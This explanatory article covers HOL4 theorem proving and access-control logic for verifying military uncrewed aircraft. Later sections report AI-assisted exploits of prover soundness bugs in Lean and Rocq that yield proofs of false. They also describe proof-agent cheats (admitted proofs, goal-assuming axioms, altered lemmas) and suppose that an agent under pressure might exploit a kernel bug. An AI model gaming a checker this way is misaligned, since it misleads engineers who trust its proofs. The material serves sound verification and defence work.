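# Formal verification of security properties in HOL4 for autonomous systems: what machine-checked proofs do and do not guarantee

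## Machine-checked proof and the autonomous systems it is applied to

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. The proofs tend to have thousands of small steps that a human referee would skim, so engineers write them in a form that a computer can check. HOL4, an interactive theorem prover for higher-order logic, is one of the programs that check them. A person or an AI system builds the proof, and HOL4 accepts the theorem only if every step follows from a few fixed rules, which are enforced by a small part of the program called the prover kernel.

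For more than a decade, Shiu-Kai Chin of Syracuse University and his collaborators have used HOL4 to study whether one can prove that a machine in a military chain of command acts only on orders from people entitled to give them. Chin, Brooks and colleagues (2018) worked from a mission statement down to a formally verified controller for the payload of an uncrewed aircraft. *A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example* (Chin, Clark and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to missions that may include AI components and applies it to a fictitious combat aircraft, the FQ-X.

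### An aircraft and the people who command it

An autonomous system here is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with little human supervision. One example is an uncrewed aircraft. A commander, Alice, decides whether its mission goes ahead, and an operator, Bob, sends it commands by radio from a ground station. An onboard AI planner works out routes, and a payload, such as a camera or a weapon, performs the mission's task. Once Alice has approved the mission, Bob may activate the payload. The planner may change the route but has no authority over the payload.

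These examples are plausible. Alice and Bob come from Chin's *Teaching Undergraduates Certified Security by Design* (2015), where a commander's "go" leads an operator to launch an application. A planner similar to the one above appears in Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020): the ground station sends requests, the aircraft's mission computer turns them into flight plans, and a separate flight computer follows the plan. Machine learning has since taken a larger role in flying aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that in July 2023 agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score) flew an XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft in the US military's top class.

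### Safety, security and two sorts of property

A design can be safe, in that it avoids accidents, without being secure against people who want the machine to misbehave. The designers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, built the original version for safety. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired professional penetration testers to attack it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they gained enough access to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they chose. This took them less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues. In February 2017 a rebuilt version took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems,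 but the helicopter kept flying safely.

Engineers try to prove both access-control and behavioural properties of such an aircraft. An access-control property limits who may cause an action, for example by requiring that the payload activate only on an authenticated command from someone with the authority to give it. A behavioural property limits which sequences of actions can occur, for example by requiring that the aircraft enter its lost-link routine if the radio link fails, whatever it was doing before. Cofer and colleagues set requirements of both kinds for the Little Bird and for a small quadcopter that served as its test bed. Taylor (2025), of Idaho National Laboratory, offers another behavioural property, for drone messages: if the order and content of the messages conform to a protocol, acting on them never takes the drone into a state that breaks its stated invariants.

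Real rules often combine access control with requirements that depend on past events. The Little Bird uses a NATO protocol under which each ground station holds a level of control that might, for example, let it point the camera but not set a new waypoint. The aircraft must ignore messages from a station whose level is too low, which is access control. It must also grant levels according to its current state, which depends on what has happened so far.

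The distinction matters most for the planner. An access-control theorem can establish that the planner never triggers the payload, but it does not show that the planner's routes are good, because the planner is authorized to choose routes and can choose a terrible one without breaking an access rule.

### What a theorem about an aircraft looks like

Every guarantee of this kind has the same form: if assumptions A hold, every behaviour of model M satisfies property P. The model is a mathematical description of the system, usually a set of states and the steps allowed between them. Write Runs(M) for all the sequences of states and actions that the model permits. The theorem is then

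A ⟹ for every r in Runs(M), P(r).

For the payload rule, P(r) holds when each activation in the run r responds to an authenticated command from a principal with authority over the payload. A principal is anything that can make a request, such as a person, a role, a cryptographic key or a program. For the lost-link rule, P(r) holds when each link failure in r leads to the lost-link routine. A specification, such as P, is a precise statement of what the system should do. The assumptions cover what must be true outside the model, for example that only Bob can sign a message with Bob's key.

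Chin gives a small theorem about Alice and Bob that makes the assumptions easy to see. Suppose that

- commanders have the authority to say "go";
- Alice is a commander;
- Alice, acting as commander, has said "go";
- the standing policy is that "go" implies "launch".

Bob, as operator, is then justified in ordering the launch. Chin proved this in HOL4 from the rules of an access-control logic, a formal language for reasoning about who says what and who may command what. This case is simple enough to follow without a computer, but the formal proof adds a complete list of what Bob relies on. A realistic policy has many more clauses, which makes that list hard to keep in one's head.

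### A valid proof about the wrong thing

An aircraft can behave in ways nobody wanted even when the proof is correct, in which case the fault lies in A, M or P.

The theorem justifies the launch only if its assumptions are true. If Alice lost her command an hour ago and nobody updated the aircraft's records, "Alice is a commander" is false, and the theorem, though still valid, no longer justifies the launch. The same is true if a key has been stolen. Cofer and colleagues accept that there is no straightforward defence once an attacker has taken over an authorised user's identity, and they exclude radio jamming because nobody can block access to the spectrum. Advocates of formal methods sometimes forget this dependence on assumptions. In *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods*, Nawaz, Malik and colleagues (2019) write that with mathematical modelling "100% accuracy is guaranteed",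 and they list the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 among accidents that mathematical analysis could have avoided. Yet they also say that the trouble began with probes that could not measure airspeed correctly. A proof that assumed correct airspeed readings would still have succeeded, though it might have helped by stating that assumption explicitly, so that someone could question it.

A proof can miss an attack if its model leaves out part of the hardware. In *Secure System Virtualization*, Nemati (2017) studied software that isolates programs running on the same processor, and found an attack on versions that researchers had verified using a model of memory without caches. Caches are small, fast stores that hold copies of recently used data, and real processors share them between programs. By measuring cache effects, Nemati could breach the isolation that the proof was supposed to guarantee.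 The theorem was still true of a machine without caches, but the real chip had them. Nemati then added countermeasures and included the data caches in the security property.

Chin deliberately models a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a message, as one-to-one, so that two messages have the same fingerprint only if they are identical. No real hash function has this property, since there are more possible messages than fingerprints of a fixed length. Engineers rely instead on nobody being able to find two different messages with the same fingerprint. The idealisation makes proofs much shorter and is probably harmless as long as the hash function resists attack, but it builds an assumption about what attackers can compute into the model, where a reader may not notice it.

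The property P may be weaker than a reader expects. An aircraft that never acts satisfies "the aircraft acts only on authorised commands", so to rule that case out, P must also require that authorised commands take effect. Chin's theorems about state machines have this two-way form. In one of them, the machine blocks a privileged instruction from an ordinary user if and only if the policy justifies blocking it. Cofer and colleagues decided that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate military user might need to do. That choice is reasonable for them, but it means that the proof still allows an authorised user to crash the aircraft.

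### What proof costs, compared with testing and model checking

Testing runs the actual software, sometimes on the actual aircraft, which no proof does, and it needs no special training in logic. But it covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Model checking covers all of them, for a finite model: a program explores every reachable state by itself and, if the property fails, returns a run that breaks it. The difficulty is size. Forty independent on-off variables already give about a trillion states. Motion adds a further problem, because, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains, nobody can in practice compute exactly which states a continuously moving system will reach, so the tool has to work with a larger set that contains them. Interactive proof gets round the counting by reasoning with symbols. Chin's state machine numbers its commands 0, 1, 2 and so on without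 end, and one theorem about command j covers them all. The price is skilled labour. A failed proof attempt may mean that the property is false or only that the user has not found the argument, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that the user has to work out which, without the automatic counterexample that a model checker supplies. (Some provers, Isabelle among them, do include tools that search for small counterexamples.)

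The effort needed for machine-checked proof has been falling. DARPA (2025) credits faster processors, better provers, more automation and a shift among engineers from verifying finished programs to developing the code and its proof together. Language models now do part of the work as well. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, describes a system in which a model proposes proof steps and the prover Isabelle accepts or rejects each one. With the models of January 2026, it already proved some lemmas that Isabelle's own automation could not. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies the idea to seL4, the verified operating-system kernel at the base of the rebuilt Little Bird's mission computer. Language models suit this work because a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, so long as the checker is sound. The checker does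 not protect against a poor choice of A, M and P, since it will accept a correct proof of a useless statement.

Machine-checked proof takes less effort than it did, but it is not yet routine. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), presented in May 2026 on behalf of the US defence department's office for advanced computing and software, describes a strategy, still in development, for getting formal methods across the "transition gap" into practice.

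### HOL4 and its relatives

HOL4 belongs to a family of theorem provers that began with Mike Gordon's work at Cambridge in the 1980s. Norrish (2004), in *The HOL theorem-proving system*, traces HOL4's line through HOL88, HOL90 and hol98, with HOL Light and ProofPower on separate branches. John Harrison's HOL Light has a simpler logical core. Isabelle/HOL uses much the same logic as HOL4 on top of a more general framework. Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Lean are instead based on dependent types, in which a type can mention a value. For example, "list of length n" can be a type, and the checker will reject a list of the wrong length. HOL provers lack dependent types, but Myreen (2024) points out in *Introduction to HOL* that Apple and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, each chose Isabelle/HOL for verifying low-level code.

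Chin chose HOL4 for practical reasons. It had a long record of soundness, a large library that included a model of the ARM instruction set, and a way to add definitions without putting the existing logic at risk. He expected his results to carry over to other higher-order provers. His current manual, *An Access-Control Logic in HOL (Trindemossen 2)* (Chin, 2026), uses the August 2025 release of HOL4.

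### From the policy to the machine

A theorem about Alice's and Bob's authority is a long way from a helicopter. To get from one to the other, a full guarantee would have to join these links:

1. The formulas of the policy express what the commander and the organisation behind her actually want.
2. The design, usually a state machine, takes only the actions that the policy permits.
3. The program does what the design describes.
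4. The compiler turns the program into machine code that behaves the same way.
5. The operating-system kernel keeps other software on board, such as a compromised camera driver, from interfering.
6. The processor executes the machine code as the model of its instructions describes, caches included.
7. The cryptography and the handling of keys ensure that a message with Bob's signature came from Bob.
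8. Sensors, control laws and motors turn a correct command into the right motion through the air.
9. The planner, or whatever stands between the planner and the controls, keeps its choices within bounds.

No project has joined all nine. Chin and colleagues started at the top, with a sequence of four models that runs from the mission to a specification of hardware behaviour. The Little Bird team worked mostly from the middle downwards, with proofs about the seL4 kernel and part of the communication code that runs on it. Their paper, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, acknowledges that the connection between these theorems and the security analysis of the whole aircraft "remains informal". The kernel proofs are also in Isabelle/HOL, while Chin's policy proofs are in HOL4, so joining them would take either a translation between the two provers or an argument on paper that no machine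 has checked.

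## How HOL4 makes a theorem, and how a proof checker can fail

Trust in the theorem that justifies Bob's launch order depends on the program that checked it, which is ordinary software and has bugs. Because of HOL4's design, the bugs that could let a false theorem through are mostly confined to the prover kernel. This design was Robin Milner's idea. At Edinburgh in the early 1970s, he led the team that developed LCF ("logic for computable functions"), an early interactive theorem prover, and ML, the programming language in which LCF's users wrote their proofs. HOL4 descends from LCF and runs in Standard ML, a later version of ML.

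### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Standard ML gives every value a type, such as whole number or text, and its compiler rejects programs that mix types up. Programmers can also declare an abstract type, whose values only one module can create, though other code can store and inspect them. According to HOL4's documentation, theorems are values of such a type, called thm, and the functions that create them are the logic's rules of inference.

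A theorem has the form Γ ⊢ t, where Γ is a set of assumptions and t is a conclusion that follows from them. Here is a stripped-down version of Bob's launch order, which treats "go" and "launch" as plain true-or-false statements:

1. {go ⇒ launch} ⊢ go ⇒ launch (by ASSUME)
2. {go} ⊢ go (by ASSUME)
3. {go ⇒ launch, go} ⊢ launch (by MP, from lines 1 and 2)

The rule ASSUME takes any formula and returns the theorem that the formula follows from itself. MP, short for modus ponens, takes a theorem that concludes "p implies q" and another that concludes p, and returns one that concludes q, with the assumptions of both. If the user gives MP a theorem that concludes "stop" instead of "go", it raises an error instead of returning a theorem. Line 3 still carries the policy and the order as assumptions. DISCH is the only one of the eight basic rules that removes an assumption, which it moves into the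 conclusion. Applying it to the policy in line 3 gives {go} ⊢ (go ⇒ launch) ⇒ launch.

Realistic proofs have far too many steps to write like this, so users work backwards with tactics. A tactic splits a goal into easier subgoals and returns an ML function that uses the kernel's rules to build a theorem for the goal from theorems for the subgoals. A tactic can contain thousands of lines of search code or try whatever a language model suggests. If it has a bug, the proof fails or produces a theorem other than the one the user wanted. The bug cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel or the underlying ML system is faulty.

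### Eight rules, and a good many more

*The HOL System LOGIC* (Pitts, 2024), which Andrew Pitts first wrote in 1991, is the official description of the logic. The logic has eight primitive rules, including ASSUME, MP and DISCH. The other five let HOL4 conclude that any term equals itself, apply a function to its argument, substitute equals for equals, conclude that functions with equal bodies are equal, and replace type variables (placeholders for types) with actual types. There are four axioms: every truth value is true or false; a function f equals the function that maps x to f(x); a choice operator picks an element with a given property whenever one exists; and an infinite type exists. Older accounts list a fifth axiom, which turned out to follow from the others.

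Pitts also shows, by interpreting types as sets, that the rules preserve truth and that the starting theory is therefore consistent. This proof is about the logic, which is smaller than the ML program that implements it. HOL4's *Structure FinalThm*, which lists the kernel's functions in the last release before 2024, has the eight rules, plus 28 more under the heading "derivable-but-primitive". A user could derive those 28 from the eight, but the developers built them in, presumably for speed. In a 2012 mailing-list discussion that Matthias Schmalz started, Mark Adams, who wrote a small prover called HOL Zero, warned that each derivable rule inside a kernel is one more place for an error. Adams put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines and most of the others at a few thousand.

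In April 2024 the kernel gained a rule that evaluates an expression directly in ML and returns a theorem stating that the expression equals the result. Proofs often need calculation, and with the older rules HOL4 has to justify every small arithmetic step as a theorem. HOL4 (2024) describes the new rule as a port from Candle, a verified prover discussed below. The rule works only on numbers and nested pairs of numbers, and a separate tool translates ordinary HOL4 functions into that form. The developers thought the change to the kernel important enough to rename the release series from Kananaskis to Trindemossen. They also had to define division by zero, and n DIV 0 is now 0. This causes no logical problem, but a HOL4 model of a program that divides by zero gets an answer where some processors would stop the program.

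### Definitions, axioms and oracles

A HOL4 user introduces new names to describe an aircraft or a policy. The safe way to do this is to define a new constant c as an expression t that the logic already contains. This is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds vocabulary without making any old statement newly provable. The definition is allowed only if the name is new, t has no free variables, and every type variable in t also occurs in the type of c.

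Pitts shows that without that last condition, a definition can make the logic inconsistent. Suppose c is defined as "type α has infinitely many elements", where α is a type variable. Because c is a truth value, its type does not mention α, so c is the same constant whichever type replaces α. But c is true if α is replaced by an infinite type and false if α is replaced by the type of truth values, which has two elements. True therefore equals false, which makes every statement provable, including the statement that the aircraft is secure.

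An axiom is a statement that the user adds without proof, and the kernel cannot check whether it contradicts the rest of the theory. Pitts repeats Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulation to theft and definition to honest toil. An engineer who needs to assume that only Bob has Bob's key does better to include this in the theorem's assumptions, to the left of the turnstile (⊢), where every reader can see it.

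HOL4 also accepts results from outside programs, which it calls oracles, such as fast solvers for propositional logic. The HOL4 course at KTH, the Swedish technical university, treats oracles as families of axioms because they give an answer without a justification. They are tolerable because HOL4 tags each theorem made this way, and every theorem derived from it inherits the tag. HOL4's manual entry *mk_oracle_thm* demonstrates this with an oracle named SimonSays. The example uses it to create the theorem "for every x, x", which means that every statement is true, and derives "false" from it in one step. The result still carries the SimonSays tag. A cruder function, mk_thm, creates any theorem on request and tags it MK_THM. The manual entry *mk_thm* says this is useful for plugging gaps temporarily, but advises against it in important proofs.

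Somebody who receives a finished HOL4 theory and has to decide whether to rely on it should do at least the following:

- Rebuild the theory from its source files with a clean copy of HOL4. Saved theories contain statements without their proofs, and the kernel turns them back into theorems when it loads them, so a person who can edit the saved file can plant a false one.
- Switch on the display of tags and look at the final theorem. The tag DISK_THM, a name that HOL4 reserves for itself, only shows that something came from a saved file. MK_THM means that somebody skipped a proof, as does the tag "cheat". The name of a solver means that the theorem depends on that solver.
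- List the axioms of the theory and of every theory it builds on. Anything beyond HOL4's own four needs a good explanation.
- Read the theorem itself, with its assumptions and types on display, and every definition it depends on.

The reading takes longest, and no tool can do it for the auditor. It also depends on the prover's display, and Adams pointed out that provers can print two different variables identically and that users can reprogram the printing.

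### Candle, a prover with a proof of its own

A HOL4 user must still trust several thousand lines of ML and the compiler that translates them. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) remove most of this need for trust for Candle, a clone of HOL Light and a close relative of HOL4. They proved in HOL4 that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their theorem covers the machine code that executes, so it goes well beyond Pitts's argument about the rules.

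The proof gives the logic a meaning in set theory and shows that the inference rules are sound under that meaning. It then shows that the kernel's functions produce only what the rules allow, and that this still holds after CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates them to machine code. Users type commands at a prompt, much as in HOL Light, and Candle uses CakeML to compile whatever they type during the session. So the guarantee has to hold for any code a user enters, including code written to forge a theorem.

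Candle still depends on HOL4, which checked its correctness proof, and on the processor and operating system behaving as the model describes. It also depends on the existence of a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic, and HOL cannot prove that existence because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Relying on HOL4 is somewhat circular, but a bug in HOL4 would matter only if it affected this particular proof and hid a real error in Candle. The more practical limitation for Chin's aircraft proofs is that Candle reads HOL Light's language, so it cannot run HOL4 theories unmodified.

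### Proofs of false in 2026

In the same 2012 discussion, Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's creator, wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models or incorrect axioms spoil many. Adams replied that once proof became a business, some contractors would be tempted to exploit such bugs. In 2026, most of the people who searched for these bugs used AI systems, and they found many.

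Some failures bypass the kernel. Provers offer shortcuts that run compiled code and accept the answer, but that answer may differ from the one given by the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) used a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string and the compiled code gives the whole original string. Evaluating the same expression both ways yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Isabelle had a similar proof of false through normalisation by evaluation, which also computes an answer outside the kernel.

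Others are faults in the kernel itself. On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker needs a metaprogram, a program that constructs definitions and proofs, running in the same process as the kernel. The developers noted that such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

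The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's authors, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account of what happened by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. When a new datatype contains another datatype, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type. This drops any parameters that no field of the datatype mentions, and the kernel never checked them. An ill-formed expression in one of those parameters could lead to a proof of false. Lean's normal interface would have caught the expression, but a metaprogram can pass the declaration directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a few lines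 on 28 July, and a fix followed within an hour.

This bug also got past comparator, according to Lean's release notes. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove 0 = 1 with the strictest checking enabled. Lean's report on the theorem listed no axioms, so an auditor would have found no trace of the bug. HOL4's tags would not reveal a kernel bug either, because they record only the shortcuts that a user takes openly. Brossard advised rechecking existing security proofs with the repaired kernel.

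More fixes to Lean came in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported that Lean's kernel could return different results for the same check depending on what it had compared earlier, and an OpenAI agent used this to produce two proofs of false. Lean's release notes also describe a memory fault that could occur only with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and errors in old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of false in Rocq. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

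### Could it happen in HOL4?

The Collatz bug could not occur in the same form in HOL4, because its kernel has no built-in support for datatypes. *Foundational, Compositional (Co)datatypes for Higher-Order Logic* (Traytel, Popescu and Blanchette) explains that HOL provers reduce a datatype to the logic's primitives. A mistake in that construction makes a definition fail rather than producing a false theorem. Selsam's bug was in an elaborate test of whether two expressions compute to the same thing, which HOL4 also lacks. In HOL4, such an equality is a theorem that somebody has to derive, unless the expressions differ only in the names of bound variables.

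Other failures apply more readily to HOL4. Its proof scripts are ML programs that run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious script has much the same opportunities as a Lean metaprogram. Adams claimed that about five lines of ML could prove false in HOL Light without leaving a trace in the prover's state. The compute rule is the other obvious risk. Before 2024, an arithmetic error in the ML system would usually have made a proof fail, because HOL4 derived its sums step by step. Now the kernel accepts the result of a calculation, so a wrong sum could become a theorem, probably without a tag. The original rule was proved correct for Candle, but that proof does not cover HOL4's port.

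Kernel bugs have occurred in the HOL family. According to Adams, most HOL systems, and perhaps all, have at some stage had trouble with operations such as substitution. Substitution is easy to get wrong. For every number x there is a y different from x, but carelessly substituting y for x gives the false statement that some y differs from itself. The notes to HOL4's releases of April 2024 and August 2025 (HOL4 (2025) is the latter) mention no soundness fix in the kernel. That is mildly reassuring, though HOL4 has far fewer users than Lean, and strong models may not have been used as much to look for bugs in it yet. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz episode on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

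A second, independently written checker helps a great deal. Lean's main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits, and the memory fault did not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime system. The Collatz disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda only because that version had an unrelated bug, which the disproof also exploited. But a second checker may be only partly independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because it ports the official kernel's treatment of datatypes. And nanoda accepted one of August's bogus proofs, which relied on an error in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition.

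HOL4 normally discards the steps of a proof once it has produced the theorem, which leaves no proof for a second program to check. A variant of the kernel can record the steps in OpenTheory, a common format for HOL provers, so that another program can replay them. Makarius Wenzel, a longtime Isabelle developer, has repeatedly asked for a HOL checker that somebody else writes and maintains and that runs on a different implementation of the programming language. He suggested CakeML as one possibility. For a weapon or an aircraft, replaying the proof in such a checker seems well worth the effort.

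### AI agents as proof writers

The same models that find kernel bugs have become very good at writing genuine proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code, a general programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and let it choose its own approach. A program called the harness checked each attempt with Rocq and returned the error message if it failed, for up to thirty attempts. The harness also blocked the usual ways to cheat: marking a proof as admitted, adding an axiom that assumes the goal, or dropping or altering the lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for programs whose parallel threads share memory, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, where earlier systems had proved barely one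 in eight.

Human proofs of the Iris lemmas have been public for years, and the model may well have seen them in training. The 72 lemmas that the agent proved in Lean are a somewhat better test, because their proofs existed in Rocq but nobody had yet translated them. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent, which can query Rocq for relevant lemmas before it commits to a step and tracks the proof as a tree of subgoals. It proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas but only 30.9% of a set that a tool had generated from C programs, which are closer to everyday code. In one case it attempted 59 steps, 48 of which failed, and finished in under three minutes. These success rates are hard to compare with those of Aria, the system of Kan and colleagues, because the lemmas and the models differ.

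Kan and colleagues argue that with a proof checker "trust is free". This is nearly right for the lemmas they chose, because those lemmas are true and so the agent had little to gain from exploiting a kernel bug. The claim is less safe when the statement might be false, as it often is when engineers first try to prove that a design is secure. An agent under pressure to finish the proof could then exploit a bug in the prover and miss the design flaw that a person would have found.

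Neither system works with HOL4. The nearest example in the HOL family is HOL Light's repository, which already contains textbook proofs that a language model translated (Bernstein 2026). An equivalent harness for HOL4 looks straightforward to build. It would have to run the agent's script in a separate process, compare the final statement with the one the engineer wrote, and reject any theorem with an unexpected tag or axiom. Given the events of July and August, it should also replay the proof in a second checker.

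## The access-control logic: proving who may command the system

In the HOL4 launch proof, "go" was a plain true-or-false statement with no record of who had said it. On an armed aircraft, "go" should lead to a launch when it comes from Alice but not when it comes from the route planner. The access-control logic adds speakers to ordinary logic, along with formulas that specify whom the aircraft should believe about what.

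### From file servers to aircraft

The logic started with office computers. In 1993 Abadi, Burrows and colleagues asked, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, how a file server on a network could determine "who is speaking?" and "who is trusted?" A user's name usually answers both questions on a single machine, but on a network, a request to delete a file may come from a workstation that acts for a user and signs with a key that a third machine has vouched for. The server may also trust the same user less at a public terminal than at the office. Abadi and colleagues treated people, machines, communication channels and keys as principals. Their server grants a request if the request follows, by formal proof, from the principals' statements and the server's own list of whom to trust.

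Ten years later, Kosiyatrakul, Older and colleagues implemented the calculus in HOL (*Implementing a Calculus for Distributed Access Control in Higher Order Logic*, 2003). Chin and his Syracuse colleague Susan Older adapted it for their textbook *Access Control, Security, and Trust* (2011). Chin's June 2026 manual implements the textbook's logic in HOL4, with proofs of its rules and worked examples. He calls the rules a command-and-control calculus. They are meant to support complete mediation, the requirement that a system authenticate and authorise every action before carrying it out. By 2015 Chin had taught the logic to undergraduates from more than fifty universities, and the only background they needed was discrete mathematics.

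### The formulas and what they mean

The simplest formulas are propositions such as release, which here means that the aircraft should release its payload. Users combine them with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (⊃). Principals can be compound too. P & Q is P and Q jointly, and P | Q, read "P quoting Q", is P reporting what Q says. Four more kinds of formula connect principals to statements and to each other:

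- **P says f.** P has stated or ordered f. When P is a key, this means that a message containing f arrived with a signature that the key verifies.
- **P controls f.** The system believes P about f. This is shorthand for (P says f) ⊃ f.
- **P speaks for Q.** Whatever P says, Q says too.
- **P reps Q on f** (short for "represents"). P may speak in Q's name about f. This is shorthand for (P | Q says f) ⊃ (Q says f).

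Quoting can also express roles. When Alice acts as commander, her order has the form "Alice | Commander says go", and the premise "Alice reps Commander on go" lets us derive "Commander says go". The same premise doesn't apply to her orders about the camera. "Speaks for" is much broader because it passes on every statement, so it suits a person's own key better than a deputy.

In this logic, a policy writer withholds authority by leaving it out of the policy, not by negating "controls". "Planner controls release" is defined as (Planner says release) ⊃ release, so "¬(Planner controls release)" means "Planner says release, and not release". An engineer who wrote this to keep the planner away from the payload would have stated in the policy that the planner is asking for a release at this moment. *New Modalities for Access Control Logics*, by Genovese and Garg, responds to limits of the existing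 logics by introducing separate operators for permission, control and ratification.

A Kripke structure gives the formulas their exact meaning. It has a set W of possible worlds, or ways things might be. A function I maps each proposition to the worlds where it is true, and a function J maps each principal to a relation on W. J(P)(w) is the set of worlds that P's relation reaches from w, and P says a formula at w exactly when the formula is true in all of them. Removing worlds from this set can only add to what P says, and if the set is empty, P says every formula.

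For compound principals,

J(P & Q) = J(P) ∪ J(Q)

J(P | Q) = J(P) ∘ J(Q), which means following P's relation and then Q's.

Now let E(f) be the set of worlds where f is true. "Not", "and" and the rest work as usual, for example E(¬f) = W − E(f). The other clauses are

E(P says f) = {w : J(P)(w) ⊆ E(f)}

E(P controls f) = E((P says f) ⊃ f)

E(P speaks for Q) = W if J(Q) ⊆ J(P), and ∅ otherwise

E(P reps Q on f) = E((P | Q says f) ⊃ (Q says f)).

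The inclusion for "speaks for" can look backwards. If P speaks for Q, then P's relation contains Q's. A principal with a larger relation says less, so Q says everything P says. The union for P & Q means that P & Q says f only when both P and Q say f. A policy with "(Alice & Carol) controls release", and no other way to authorize release, therefore makes the aircraft wait for both Alice and Carol.

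### Rules that HOL4 has to prove

Chin built the logic from definitions, as a conservative extension, and added no axioms. A formula is a value of a datatype, that is, a finite tree made with constructors such as "says", "controls" and "prop", which turns a name like "release" into a formula. A recursive function computes E(f) from the tree. One more definition, written "sat", states when a structure satisfies a formula:

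(M, Oi, Os) sat f ⟺ E(f) = W.

Here M is the Kripke structure, and Oi and Os are orderings of integrity and secrecy levels. The formula has to be true at every world of M. The rule for "controls" is then an ordinary HOL4 theorem, with ⇒ as HOL4's own implication:

In the access-control logic, if a principal P makes a statement f and has authority over f, then f holds. The HOL4 theorem expresses this for every Kripke structure M, integrity ordering Oi and security ordering Os: ⊢ ∀ M Oi Os P f. (M, Oi, Os) sat (P says f) ⇒ (M, Oi, Os) sat (P controls f) ⇒ (M, Oi, Os) sat f.

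An ML function applies the theorem to the user's premises, so a HOL4 proof can follow the textbook proof line by line while the prover's kernel checks it. If Chin had copied a rule incorrectly, he could not have proved it.

The soundness proofs also give some evidence that the definitions are right. If someone had written J(P) ⊆ J(Q) in the clause for "speaks for", the soundness proof for the rule that engineers expect would have failed. But the proofs cannot show that "says" is a good model of an order given over a noisy radio.

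### A release order, derived and checked

Suppose the aircraft holds the commander's public key K and a rule about who may order a release. A signed message arrives.

1. K speaks for Commander (premise)
2. Commander controls release (premise)
3. K says release (premise, from the message)
4. Commander says release (from 1 and 3)
5. release (from 2 and 4)

The steps are sound in every Kripke structure. At any world w where line 3 is true, J(K)(w) lies inside E(release). By line 1, J(Commander)(w) lies inside J(K)(w), so it also lies inside E(release), which is what line 4 means. Line 2 is "if Commander says release, then release", so release is true at w.

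In practice, line 1 is often itself derived from other premises. Abadi and colleagues derive it from a certificate. A certification authority S has a key K_S, and the aircraft's makers install the premises that K_S speaks for S and that S controls "K speaks for Commander". When a certificate arrives in which K_S says "K speaks for Commander", line 1 follows. The commander can then change keys without anyone reprogramming the aircraft. But no certificate supports K_S itself, and however many authorities are added, someone must decide to trust the last key in the chain without a certificate.

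Abadi and colleagues considered and rejected an axiom that would let every principal appoint others to speak for it. If the principal is a group, any member could use the axiom to add members. On the aircraft, one operator could enrol another without asking anybody.

Here is a small structure in which to check the derivation. It has two worlds, a and b, and release is true only at a. The relations are

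J(K) = {(a,a), (b,a), (b,b)}

J(Commander) = {(a,a), (b,b)}

J(Planner) = {(a,a), (b,a)}.

| Formula | At a | At b |
|---|---|---|
| release | true | false |
| K speaks for Commander | true | true |
| Commander controls release | true | true |
| K says release | true | false |
| Commander says release | true | false |
| Planner says release | true | true |

At world a, all three premises are true, and so is release. At b, release is false, so at least one premise should fail there. The premise "K says release" fails because the key's relation from b reaches b itself. The commander says "not release" at b, while K says neither "release" nor "not release". This is allowed because K speaking for the commander does not require K to say everything the commander says.

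A rule has to hold in every structure, so a single structure can illustrate or refute a rule but cannot prove it. This structure also shows that no sound proof can derive release from the policy and the planner's statement. "Planner says release" and the two lines of policy are true at both worlds, but release is false at b.

In HOL4, a person has to find such a countermodel, but in other logics in this family, an algorithm can answer the question. Genovese and Garg's logic, for example, is decidable, and its proof search always terminates.

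### An air strike by relay

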